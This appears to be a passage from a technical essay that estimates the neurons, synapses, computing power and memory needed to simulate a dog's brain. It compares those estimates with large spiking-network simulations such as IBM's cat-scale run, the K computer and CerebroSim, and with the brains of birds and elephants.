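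They report that the typical error for any one brain is under 10 percent. A bigger problem is that they studied only two dogs. A 7.45-kilogram mixed breed had 1.8 billion neurons, 429 million of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. A 32-kilogram golden retriever had 2.6 billion, with 623 or 627 million in the cortex (the paper gives both figures). Dogs' brains vary at least twofold in size, so very small and very large breeds could fall outside this range.

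The count also leaves out the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, and dogs rely heavily on smell. In a raccoon, the bulb had 56 million neurons, less than 3 percent of the brain's total. Even if a dog's bulb had several times as many as the raccoon's, including it would raise the dog's total by only about a tenth.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
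|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 35 g | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Raccoon | 34 g | 2.1 billion | 438 million |
| Dog (average of two) | 86 g | 2.25 billion | 528 million |
| Striped hyena | 99 g | 3.9 billion | 495 million |
| Lion | 199 g | 4.7 billion | 545 million |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| Human | about 1,400 g | 86 billion | 12–16 billion |

The brown bear has four times as many neurons as a dog but fewer than half as many in its cortex. Nearly all the bear's other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement. A dog's cerebellum also has most of its neurons, three quarters of the total. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues think the number of cortical neurons is the better guide to an animal's abilities, and they predict that dogs of these sizes think more flexibly than cats. They add that this is largely a matter of opinion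 until someone tests the two species directly.

A dog has 2.25 billion neurons, 2.6 percent of the human total. It has 3.3 to 4.4 percent as many cortical neurons as a human, if humans have the 12 to 16 billion that *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports. Three percent is a reasonable round number for both.

### How many synapses?

Nobody seems to have published a synapse count for a whole dog's brain either. Multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron gives an estimate, but that average differs enormously between parts of the brain. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren, 2022) gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for a pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, and only about five for a granule cell, by far the most common type in the cerebellum. The cerebellum also has a few very large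 neurons, called Purkinje cells, with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each. If a dog's cerebellum has the same mix of cells as a human's, it has between 12 and 45 billion synapses. That is less than 1 percent of five trillion, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the cortex.

Another carnivore would be the best guide to a dog's cortex. Ananthanarayanan (2009), describing brain simulations at IBM, listed a cat with 763 million neurons and 6.1 trillion synapses, or 8,000 per neuron. He gave the same ratio for the mouse and the rat, so it looks more like a shared assumption than three measurements. His neuron count for the cat is also three times what Jardim-Messeder and colleagues later found in a cat's cortex, and higher than the count for a dog's.

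The human figures imply a similar number. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose author used an AI model for rough calculations, gives 170 trillion synapses for 86 billion neurons, an average of about 2,000 per neuron. If the cerebellum has very few of these synapses, the 16 billion cortical neurons must have about 10,000 each.

| Method | Synapses in a dog's brain |
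|---|---|
| 528 million cortical neurons × 1,000 | 0.5 trillion |
| 528 million cortical neurons × 8,000 | 4.2 trillion |
| 2.25 billion neurons × 2,000 | 4.5 trillion |
| 528 million cortical neurons × 10,000 | 5.3 trillion |

Beren prefers the low figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron, partly because some kinds of cortical neurons probably have fewer synapses than others, and partly because 1,000 is easy to work with. According to *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, synapses per cortical neuron differ by less than a factor of ten among mammals, with more in primates than in rodents, so using numbers from other mammals is unlikely to cause an error much larger than that. Five trillion synapses is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

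The granule cells also cast doubt on part of the human estimate. Carlsmith's upper figure of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses implies 10,000 for every neuron in the brain, including the tens of billions of granule cells. Counting only the cortex gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, about a sixth as many. His range for the whole brain still reaches 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s because his allowance for the neurons alone reaches that figure.

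### Operations per second

Taking 3 percent of the human estimates gives these figures for a dog:

| What the computer has to do | Human, FLOP/s | Dog, FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's tasks, by any method | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>–3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | up to 3 |
| Copy the spikes between neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 30 |
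| Copy the electrical activity inside neurons | 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 300,000 |
| Copy the chemistry as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 300 million |

The range for the brain's tasks comes from Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy, and the other rows come from the three levels of emulation that AI Impacts lists. Carlsmith's central figure is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and the dog's share of that is 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of what an H100 can do. Colossus 2 could in theory run five copies of the electrical model, but the chemical model would need 200 sites of that size.

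Adding up the computation for the dog's neurons and synapses provides a check on the number. The simplest common model neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 2.25 billion of them need between 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. If five trillion synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and each spike requires 1 to 100 operations, they add between 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The total is about 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, within the range for the brain's tasks. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments would need roughly 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, not counting synapses.

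The firing rate is a human figure, because no average for a dog's whole brain seems to be available. A dog's rate is probably similar. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues note that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and since spikes use a lot of energy, a dog's neurons probably can't fire much more often than ours.

The comparison with one chip also needs correcting, because peak speeds depend on matrix units, which are of little use for simulating spiking neurons. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell Ultra reaches 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so the simple model neurons could take anywhere from a tenth of a chip to slightly more than one.

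Moravec scaled by size instead of counting cells, and put the human brain at 100 million MIPS. The two dogs' brains averaged 6 percent of a human brain's mass, which gives a dog 6 million MIPS, or 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second. (Moravec rated Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for choosing chess moves, so it had reached half a dog.)

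Scaling from a human brain to a dog's by mass overstates the dog's share of the neurons by a factor of about two. In most mammals other than primates, neurons get larger and more widely spaced as brains grow. The golden retriever's cortex was 84 percent heavier than the smaller dog's but had only 46 percent more neurons. The twofold error is small compared with the uncertainty in the human estimate, which spans a factor of 10,000.

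### Storing the connections

At four bytes per synapse, five trillion synapses take up 20 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them takes 250 chips. The newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 70 are enough.

Each synapse needs at least about four bytes if any neuron can connect to any other. Suppose 250 chips divide up the neurons, nine million to each, and every chip stores the synapses that lead to its own neurons. Numbering nine million neurons takes 24 bits, or three bytes, and the remaining byte can hold the strength of the synapse. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that synapses within one area of cortex can differ about 30-fold in size, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mice in which size reliably predicted strength. One byte's 256 values can cover a 30-fold range in steps of 1.3 percent,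 which is probably finer than a noisy synapse needs. The average size of a synapse is about the same across species, so a dog's synapses shouldn't need more bytes than a human's.

Real simulations have used more memory, since they may also store delays, recent activity or rules for learning. IBM's cat-scale simulation had 9 trillion synapses, according to Gizmodo. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reports that it ran on 147,456 processors with a gigabyte of memory each, which is up to 16 bytes per synapse. At 16 bytes per synapse, simulating a dog's brain would take 80 terabytes, the memory of 1,000 H100s.

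Two of the estimates for the human brain suggest similar amounts for a dog's. The lowest storage figure in Sandberg and Bostrom's study was about 600 terabytes, and a dog's 3 percent share of that is 18 terabytes. Schons's estimates of 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human imply between 500 and 650 for a dog. El Capitan has 5,400 terabytes of memory, enough for dozens of dog brains even at 16 bytes per synapse.

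A program that only had to behave like a dog might need far less memory, because it wouldn't have to store the dog's wiring. Beren compares parts of the human brain with AI programs that do similar work, assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron. He estimates that the language areas have 400 to 700 billion synapses, about the number of parameters in PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. He puts the auditory cortex at 700 billion to a trillion synapses, far more than the 1.2 billion parameters OpenAI's Whisper uses to transcribe speech nearly as well as people.

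Beren's method gives an estimate of 528 billion synapses in a dog's cortex. If a dog-like program needed one 16-bit parameter for each synapse, it would take up about a terabyte, roughly the memory of 13 H100s. At Whisper's ratio of parameters to synapses, it would take up less than 2 gigabytes and run on a phone. But Whisper does only one of the auditory cortex's jobs, so that figure is probably much too low.

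### What 250 chips would spend their time doing

A simulation must also read the connections from memory fast enough to keep pace with the animal. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes per second. The next table shows how many H100s each part of the work would need for five trillion synapses of four bytes each, with one operation per update. It compares a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, once per second on average, with one that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds.

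| Part of the work | Update on arrival of a spike | Update every 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.005 | 50 |
| Reading from memory | 6 | 60,000 |
| Storage | 250 | 250 |

Updating everything at every step would take about as many chips as two Summit supercomputers have, and all but 50 of them would be needed only for their memory. Programmers can often avoid this. If the effects of all the synapses on a neuron fade at the same rate after a spike, one running total per neuron can replace thousands of separate updates. This shortcut doesn't work when each synapse has its own changing state.

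If the simulation makes updates only when spikes arrive, storage determines how many chips it needs, and their arithmetic units are almost entirely idle. Reading speed would become a tighter limit than storage only if the average neuron fired more than 40 times per second. Simulating a dog's brain therefore requires less of arithmetic, where chips improve fastest, than of storage or reading speed.

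Splitting the simulated brain across 250 chips also requires sending each chip the spikes from the others. If each neuron fires once per second and four bytes identify the neuron that fired, sending every spike to every chip would deliver 9 gigabytes per second to each. Over links that carry 100 gigabytes per second, this takes 9 percent of the time. If the chips exchange spikes every millisecond and pass them on in eight rounds of 10 microseconds, latency takes another 8 percent. This leaves more than four fifths of each millisecond for simulating the neurons and synapses, so in theory the simulation can keep pace with a real dog's brain. These calculations assume a well-organised program and spikes spread evenly over time. Bursts of activity could overload the network.

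At the prices paid for the first Colossus, 250 H100s would cost around $9 million. They would draw 375 kilowatts, counting their share of the site's power. If a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, a dog's brain runs on about half a watt.

### Which assumptions matter most

Uncertainty about dogs contributes little to the uncertainty of the estimate. What the computer has to copy matters far more:

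| Assumption | Values compared | Change in operations | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dog | small mixed breed or golden retriever | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Synapses per cortical neuron | 1,000 or 10,000 | up to × 10 | × 10 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 or 1 per second | up to × 10 | none |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 or 100 | up to × 100 | none |
| Memory per synapse | 1 or 16 bytes | none | × 16 |
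| When synapses update | on arrival of a spike or every 0.1 ms | up to × 100,000 | little |
| Level of detail | spikes only or full chemistry | × 10 million | very large |

Some of these changes are upper limits because they affect only the operations used to simulate synapses. For example, raising the firing rate tenfold hardly changes the total if most of the operations go to updating neurons.

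For a model that copies only the connections and spikes in a dog's brain, the memory estimate is fairly stable. With 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron and one byte per synapse, the model takes up half a terabyte, which requires seven H100s or two Blackwell Ultras. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and 16 bytes per synapse, it takes up 84 terabytes, or about 1,050 H100s. In both cases, a single chip of either type has too little memory, but a few hundred Blackwell Ultras have enough.

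More detailed models have no such limit. Simulating a dog's brain with its full chemistry needs 300 million H100s for arithmetic alone. Counting neurons in more dogs would not make that figure more certain, because it depends on whether the model has to include the chemistry at all.

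## What have the largest brain simulations shown?

Supercomputers can run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but no large simulation behaves like an animal. In 2013, a supercomputer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of a network with nearly as many neurons as a dog's brain. Large simulations have become faster since, but they still run much more slowly than a living brain, mainly because moving data takes so long.

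### One time step

A simulator divides the neurons among a machine's processors and moves them all forward together, usually by 0.1 or 1 millisecond of biological time. Each step has four parts:

1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which of them fire.
2. It sends a list of those neurons to the processors that hold their targets.
3. Each processor looks up the synapses that the arriving spikes reach, and adds their weights to the inputs of the receiving neurons.
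4. The processors wait for the slowest one before they start the next step.

Processors can update neurons efficiently because the neurons' data can be stored in memory in the order it is needed. Delivering spikes is less efficient because a neuron's targets are scattered through memory, and the processor does little more than one addition for each target it fetches. Processors also read memory in blocks, commonly of 64 bytes, so one may have to read 64 bytes to change a 4-byte number. Faster arithmetic helps little when the processor spends most of its time waiting for those blocks.

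Sending the spikes is inefficient for a similar reason. A network link reaches its full speed only with messages of several kilobytes, and a list of the neurons that fired in the last millisecond is usually much shorter. Chips can do other work during some of the delay. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had each graphics chip process the spikes from its own neurons while spikes from other chips were still on their way.

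### IBM's cat

The best-known dispute about brain simulation concerns a network that IBM announced in November 2009. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes the network, which had 1.6 billion simulated neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses. It ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and filled nearly all of the machine's 144 terabytes of memory. The simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

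The neurons were point neurons, which have a single voltage and no branches. According to Modha (2009), who led the work, the synapses imitated four types found in the cortex and changed their strength with use. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortex. When the team stimulated the network, activity spread through its layers in a pattern much like those measured in real brains. In other runs, the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does.

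The simulation ran more slowly when the network was busier. Lu and colleagues report that it ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second that the average neuron fired. At the 19 spikes per second they list for this run, simulating one second of activity would take more than three hours. Modha's own summary gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times, which fits a much quieter network.

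Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. His main objection was that a network of point neurons is missing 99.999 percent of the brain, according to the Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). The simulated neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels, and he considered their synapses trivial.

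Modha had not claimed to have built a cat brain. He wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) says he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain. By later counts, the model had six times as many neurons as a cat's cortex and three times as many as a dog's, so "cat-scale" understated its number of neurons.

Markram was right that the model left out most of the biology, but his more detailed models didn't behave like animals either. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* points out that neither group's model had senses or any way to control muscles. The activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behavior.

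The prize was for the computing, which was a real achievement. IEEE Spectrum quotes a researcher on a related project who was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent across the machine's 147,456 processors. Because every processor waits for the slowest, an uneven split would have slowed the whole network.

### From a dog's neuron count to a human's

The 2013 run on Japan's K computer came closest to the size of a dog's brain. It had 1.73 billion neurons, about three quarters of a dog's total, and 10.4 trillion synapses, about twice the estimate for a dog. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the simulation used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes per simulated second, or 2,400 times slower than real time. At that speed, one day of a dog's life would take six and a half years to simulate. The researchers connected the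 neurons at random because they wanted to test the machine and their software and did not expect to learn anything about the brain.

The run used about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of memory. Each synapse between excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, took 24 bytes. If every synapse took that much, together they would fill only a quarter of the petabyte. The lookup tables that connect arriving spikes to synapses can take up a lot of the rest. If every processor kept one 8-byte entry for each neuron in the network, those entries would fill 14 of its 16 gigabytes. RIKEN credits new data structures with making the simulation possible.

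Lu and colleagues list a later run on the same computer with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. It had 3.5 times as many neurons as the first run and used fewer processors, yet it ran more than seven times faster. Its wiring depended on the distance between neurons, which keeps more spikes local. Better software probably helped too. Because the hardware was the same, a lack of arithmetic capacity is unlikely to explain why the first run was so slow.

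IBM had meanwhile been building larger simulations. *SC2012 Compass* (2012) describes a run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time. Later that year, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported in *10^14* a run with 530 billion neurons on Sequoia, another Livermore supercomputer, using 1.57 million processor cores. That is six times as many neurons as a human has, but they averaged only about 260 synapses each. They were copies of the simplified neurons in TrueNorth, a chip that IBM was designing, and their wiring was based on a map of the macaque monkey's brain. The run covered 500 steps of one millisecond and was 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes to simulate. Wong and colleagues said that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

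Lu and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as the human brain and wiring based on brain scans. It had 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on 14,012 graphics chips. They published a journal version in 2024.

| Network of point neurons | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Dawn, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | 147,456 processors | 643 per spike per second |
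| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1.57 million cores | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | 2,400 |
| K computer, later run | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 processors | 322 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65–119 |

Only part of the large speed gain in the last row is a real advance. The K computer runs used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, while Lu and colleagues used steps of 1 millisecond and so needed a tenth as many. They also gave each neuron in the cortex 1,000 synapses, perhaps a tenth of the real number. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) says that no published simulator for graphics chips had scaled to a whole cluster with the accuracy neuroscience needs.

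The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when the average neuron fired 7 times per second, and 119 times slower when it fired 30 times. About four times as many spikes took less than twice as long, so at the lower rate most of the time must have gone on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes. Reading memory is a likely cause. Each chip has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read a terabyte per second, so reading all of it once takes 16 milliseconds. A program that did this at every 1-millisecond step would run 16 times slower than real time before it did any arithmetic. The chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle. In the calculation that used them best, each chip reached about 0.15 trillion operations per second, less than 2 percent of its peak.

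Spreading the network over 16 times as many chips would cut the reading time to a millisecond, but more than 200,000 chips would then have to exchange spikes a thousand times per second.

A computer can simulate far fewer neurons when each one is modeled in more detail. In 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues simulated a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. They used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (individual computers), or about 60 neurons per node. Lu and colleagues put up to 61 million simpler point neurons on a single graphics chip.

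### CerebroSim

The most informative run so far is in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the supercomputer LineShine. The neurons were again leaky integrate-and-fire. Brain scans determined how many neurons went into each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connected, and the program drew the individual connections at random.

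Most of the engineering went into sending spikes. The average message was 357 bytes, but the network runs at full speed only with messages of about 8 kilobytes, so a message of average length would use about 4.4 percent of a link's bandwidth. Each of the 295,000 processes (16 to a node) also had to reach about 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues therefore sent messages in stages, with relay nodes merging those going the same way and passing them on together.

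They also take advantage of the time a spike needs to travel down an axon. In this model, a spike arrives an average of 76 steps after the neuron fires, and the program can send it at any time before then, while the processors do other work. Only spikes with very short delays have to be sent right away. With both methods, the whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with a standard method, in which every process receives many spikes it doesn't need and has to filter them out.

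Delivering the spikes causes another problem when several threads on a node work at once. Suppose a neuron's input is 5, and one thread has to add 2 while another has to add 3. If both read the 5 before either writes its answer, the result is 7 or 8 instead of 10. Programs usually prevent this by making one thread wait for the other. Feng and colleagues instead assign each neuron to a single thread. Every thread checks all the arriving spikes but updates only its own neurons, so two threads never change the same input.

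The program can save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. It uses the same random seed each time, so the targets, weights and delays don't change. In a test on part of the brain, a more compact index cut memory use to 65 percent of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8 percent.

This saving would not apply to a copy of a particular dog's brain. A random seed can reproduce connections that the program drew at random, but a real dog's wiring reflects its growth and experience, so the simulation would have to store it. The method also requires synapses that never change. All of CerebroSim's synapses are static, so its network can't learn.

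#### How well it scales

Feng and colleagues measured weak scaling by enlarging the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432. The computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds at every size. Efficiency at the full size was 91 percent with communication included, or 77 percent with network setup and shutdown included as well.

For strong scaling, they ran networks of fixed size on more and more nodes:

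| Network | Nodes | Efficiency | Speedup from the extra nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter brain | 576 to 9,216 | 90% | 14.4 |
| Half brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% | 3.7 |
| Half brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% | 5.7 |
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% | 3.8 |

The speedups are the efficiency multiplied by the increase in nodes. The whole brain needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, so its test covers only a fourfold increase. The half-brain test went further, and doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made that network only about 1.5 times faster, because each node no longer had enough computing to do while messages were in transit. More nodes would also speed up the whole-brain network, but presumably only until it reached the same limit.

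These results count heavily against Végh's lower estimates of how much parallel processors can speed up a brain simulation. The quarter-brain test began with 350,000 cores. If the speedup could never exceed 10,000, that many cores would already have reached 97 percent of that limit. Adding the remaining nodes would then have made the network less than 3 percent faster, but it made the network 14 times faster. His highest estimate, 10 million, is still possible, and the half-brain result supports his general point that communication eventually sets a limit.

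CerebroSim performed 24.44 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of the combined peak of its nodes. A simulation can scale well while making little use of the arithmetic units, because each added node brings more memory and network links as well as more cores. The measured 1.1 percent supports what Zanichelli and colleagues concluded about memory and the links between chips.

Feng and colleagues don't say how much biological time their runs covered, so readers can't work out how fast the network ran compared with a brain. The scaling figures don't help, because they only compare CerebroSim runs with each other. The network was slower than the K computer's in 2013 if the roughly 2,900 seconds of computation covered one second of activity, but faster than Lu and colleagues' if it covered 100 seconds.

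### Networks that keep up with the animal

Some large networks do run in real time. Lu and colleagues list a million-neuron model of the cerebellum that took 0.88 seconds per simulated second on four graphics chips. Another, with a billion neurons, roughly the size of a cat's cerebellum, took 0.78 seconds on 1,280 processors.

The cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate because its wiring is regular and it has few synapses per neuron. Lu and colleagues put the average at 85, compared with thousands in the cortex. A dog's cerebellum has about 1.7 billion neurons, so a real-time model looks feasible with existing hardware. A human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, however, ran 416 times slower than real time on the K computer. The cortex would be the hard part of a dog's brain to simulate because it has nearly all the synapses.

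The time per step limits how fast a small network can run. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, keeping pace with the animal leaves 100 microseconds for all four parts of a step, and running ten times faster leaves 10. On LineShine, a single hop between nodes takes 1.07 microseconds, so about nine hops in a row would use up those 10 microseconds, and adding processors doesn't shorten a hop. Researchers who want to watch months of learning in a few days need this kind of speedup, even for a network that fits easily on one machine.

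Neuromorphic computers are designed to reduce this problem. They keep each group of neurons and its synapses in memory beside a small processor, and they send spikes as tiny packets, so short messages waste less of the network's capacity. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has a million simple cores and was designed to run up to a billion neurons in real time. Intel says Hala Point, which it announced in 2024, can run 1.15 billion neurons up to 20 times faster than a biological brain. Darwin Monkey, a machine that Zhejiang University in China announced in 2025, has more than 2 billion neurons, about as many as a dog.

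Hala Point has room for 128 billion synapses and Darwin Monkey for somewhat over 100 billion, each only 2 to 3 percent of the estimate for a dog. Their neurons average between 50 and about 110 synapses, compared with more than 2,000 for a dog's. Memory close to the processor is fast but limited, so these machines gain speed partly by having fewer connections.

### What the networks did

None of the large networks saw, smelled or moved anything. Most produced spontaneous activity, which the researchers compared with recordings or used to measure the machine's performance.

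Lu and colleagues went furthest in matching a real person. They adjusted their model to reproduce signals from a brain scanner, and reported a correlation above 0.65 between the model and the person during an image-judging task. Some agreement is expected because they fitted the model to scans. A scanner signal also averages over large numbers of neurons (a single block of cortex in this model has more than 800,000), and many different patterns of spikes could produce the same average.

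Feng and colleagues compared a normal version of their network with an epileptic one. In their plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons in four blocks of the cortex, the epileptic version fired more irregularly and in clusters. The comparison may be useful for studying epilepsy, but they acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match scanner signals well, and that no recording method captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at once.

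Much smaller models have come closer to behaving like an animal. Some roundworm models control a simulated body and reproduce part of the animal's behaviour, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known activity of some of its circuits. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for both animals, but not for a dog. Even in the worm and the fly, nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. Modellers therefore have to guess the strengths of many connections, and a larger computer can't replace the missing measurements.

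## Do equal operation counts give equal intelligence?

Equal operation counts don't give equal intelligence, because a count leaves out how a system organises its operations and what it has learned. A chip can do the same task hundreds of times faster or slower depending on how the program arranges the arithmetic. Brains with similar numbers of neurons can also differ in what they do well.

### One layer at three speeds

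The number format alone can change a machine's FLOP/s rating more than a hundredfold, as it does for the supercomputer Lux. Even in a single format, the amount of useful work a machine does depends heavily on the program.

A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can have a million weights, one for each input-output pair. In a typical language model, nearly all the weights affect the result, and the layer is called dense. In a brain, most possible connections don't exist and most neurons are silent at any moment. If each input connected to only 100 outputs and only 10 inputs were active, just 1,000 of the million weights would matter, and the layer would be called sparse.

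The table shows how fast an H100 could process this sparse layer using each of three methods. The speeds are for 16-bit weights and a network too large to fit in the small, fast memory on the chip.

| Method | Weights read per set of inputs | Limit | Sets of inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the weights, on hundreds of sets at once | very few, because the sets share them | arithmetic | 500 million |
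| Fetch only the 1,000 weights that matter | 1,000, in blocks of 64 bytes | memory | 50 million |
| Use all the weights, on one set at a time | 1 million | memory | 1.7 million |

Although 99.9 percent of the first method's arithmetic is on weights that make no difference, the method is the fastest because the matrix units reuse each weight hundreds of times. Fetching only the useful weights takes a thousandth of the arithmetic but is ten times slower.

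But the first method needs hundreds of independent sets of inputs. A single simulated animal supplies one set at a time, because what it senses next depends on what it just did. For one animal, fetching only the useful weights is the best of the three methods, and it reaches about 0.01 percent of the chip's rated speed.

### One chip or a thousand?

The hardware needed for a given number of operations depends on whether the arithmetic is dense or sparse. If a human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and each receives one spike per second, a program that does one addition per spike needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. That is a tenth of an H100's peak, so by operation count alone, one chip seems more than enough.

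A chip gets close to its peak speed only on dense grids, though. If a tenth of the possible connections between nearby neurons exist, grids that cover all the synapses have 10<sup>15</sup> entries, most of them zero. Processing every entry, including the zeros, 100 times a second takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, the peak speed of a hundred H100s.

The need for memory further raises the number of chips required. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 had enough arithmetic to run a circuit the size of a human brain at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Storing the circuit would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it, so the hardware is much better suited to running many copies than one.

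Moving the data also takes energy. Cannell calculates that reading every connection from separate memory chips 100 times a second would use about 300 kilowatts, because each bit has to travel around 3 centimetres. A brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, which he estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient.

A good reply in favor of the single chip is that a program doesn't have to store the brain's synapses. Someone who added 100 bits of lasting knowledge every second for 25 years would accumulate about 10 gigabytes. An H100 can hold eight times that much and could read the 10 gigabytes 330 times a second. The synapses could hold far more, but much of what they hold may be duplicated. For example, the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each part of the view, while a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

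The dispute then depends on whether a compact store of knowledge can also be fast. A table of every product up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries and gives each answer in one step. The rules of long multiplication fit on a card, but using them takes nine small products and several additions. The table should suit brains, which have plenty of synapses but very little time for each step, while the rules should suit chips, which have plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory. A program designed for chips might therefore need much less storage than a brain but many more operations. Nobody has written a program with all of a brain's abilities, so for now 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second could mean one chip or a thousand.

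### Crows, parrots and elephants

Animal brains vary widely in size, so comparing species is another way to check whether size predicts ability. Brain mass alone predicts it poorly. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports that parrots and corvids (the crow family) have brains of 1 to 25 grams, yet show abilities comparable to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. For comparison, a dog's brain weighs 86 grams.

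Part of the explanation is that birds' brains are more densely packed with neurons. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted the brain cells of 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds, which include crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Vanderbilt University's release *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) gives the example of a macaw, whose brain is the size of a walnut in its shell but has more forebrain neurons than the lemon-sized brain of a macaque monkey.

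*Bird brains* suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, closely packed neurons. The short distances between neurons may also let signals arrive sooner. If so, a bird would get more steps of computation per second than a mammal with the same number of neurons, and comparing neuron counts would not show this difference.

The location of the neurons matters as well as the number. The pallium is the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to a mammal's cortex. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that the ratio of neurons in the pallium or cortex to neurons in the cerebellum is 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

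A songbird and a dog can therefore have the same operation count and quite different brains. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives a maximum of 2.17 billion neurons for songbirds. Lewis assigns them all to the pallium, but the figure is probably a total for the whole brain. A dog has 2.25 billion, so the estimate for each animal is about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. But at a ratio of 0.98, the songbird has about a billion neurons in its pallium, twice as many as the dog has in its cortex.

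Elephants are the opposite case. *Brain Efficiency* gives them about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but only about 6 billion in the cortex. Nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum. An elephant should therefore need three times as much computing as a human if we count all its neurons, but less than half as much if we count only those in the cortex.

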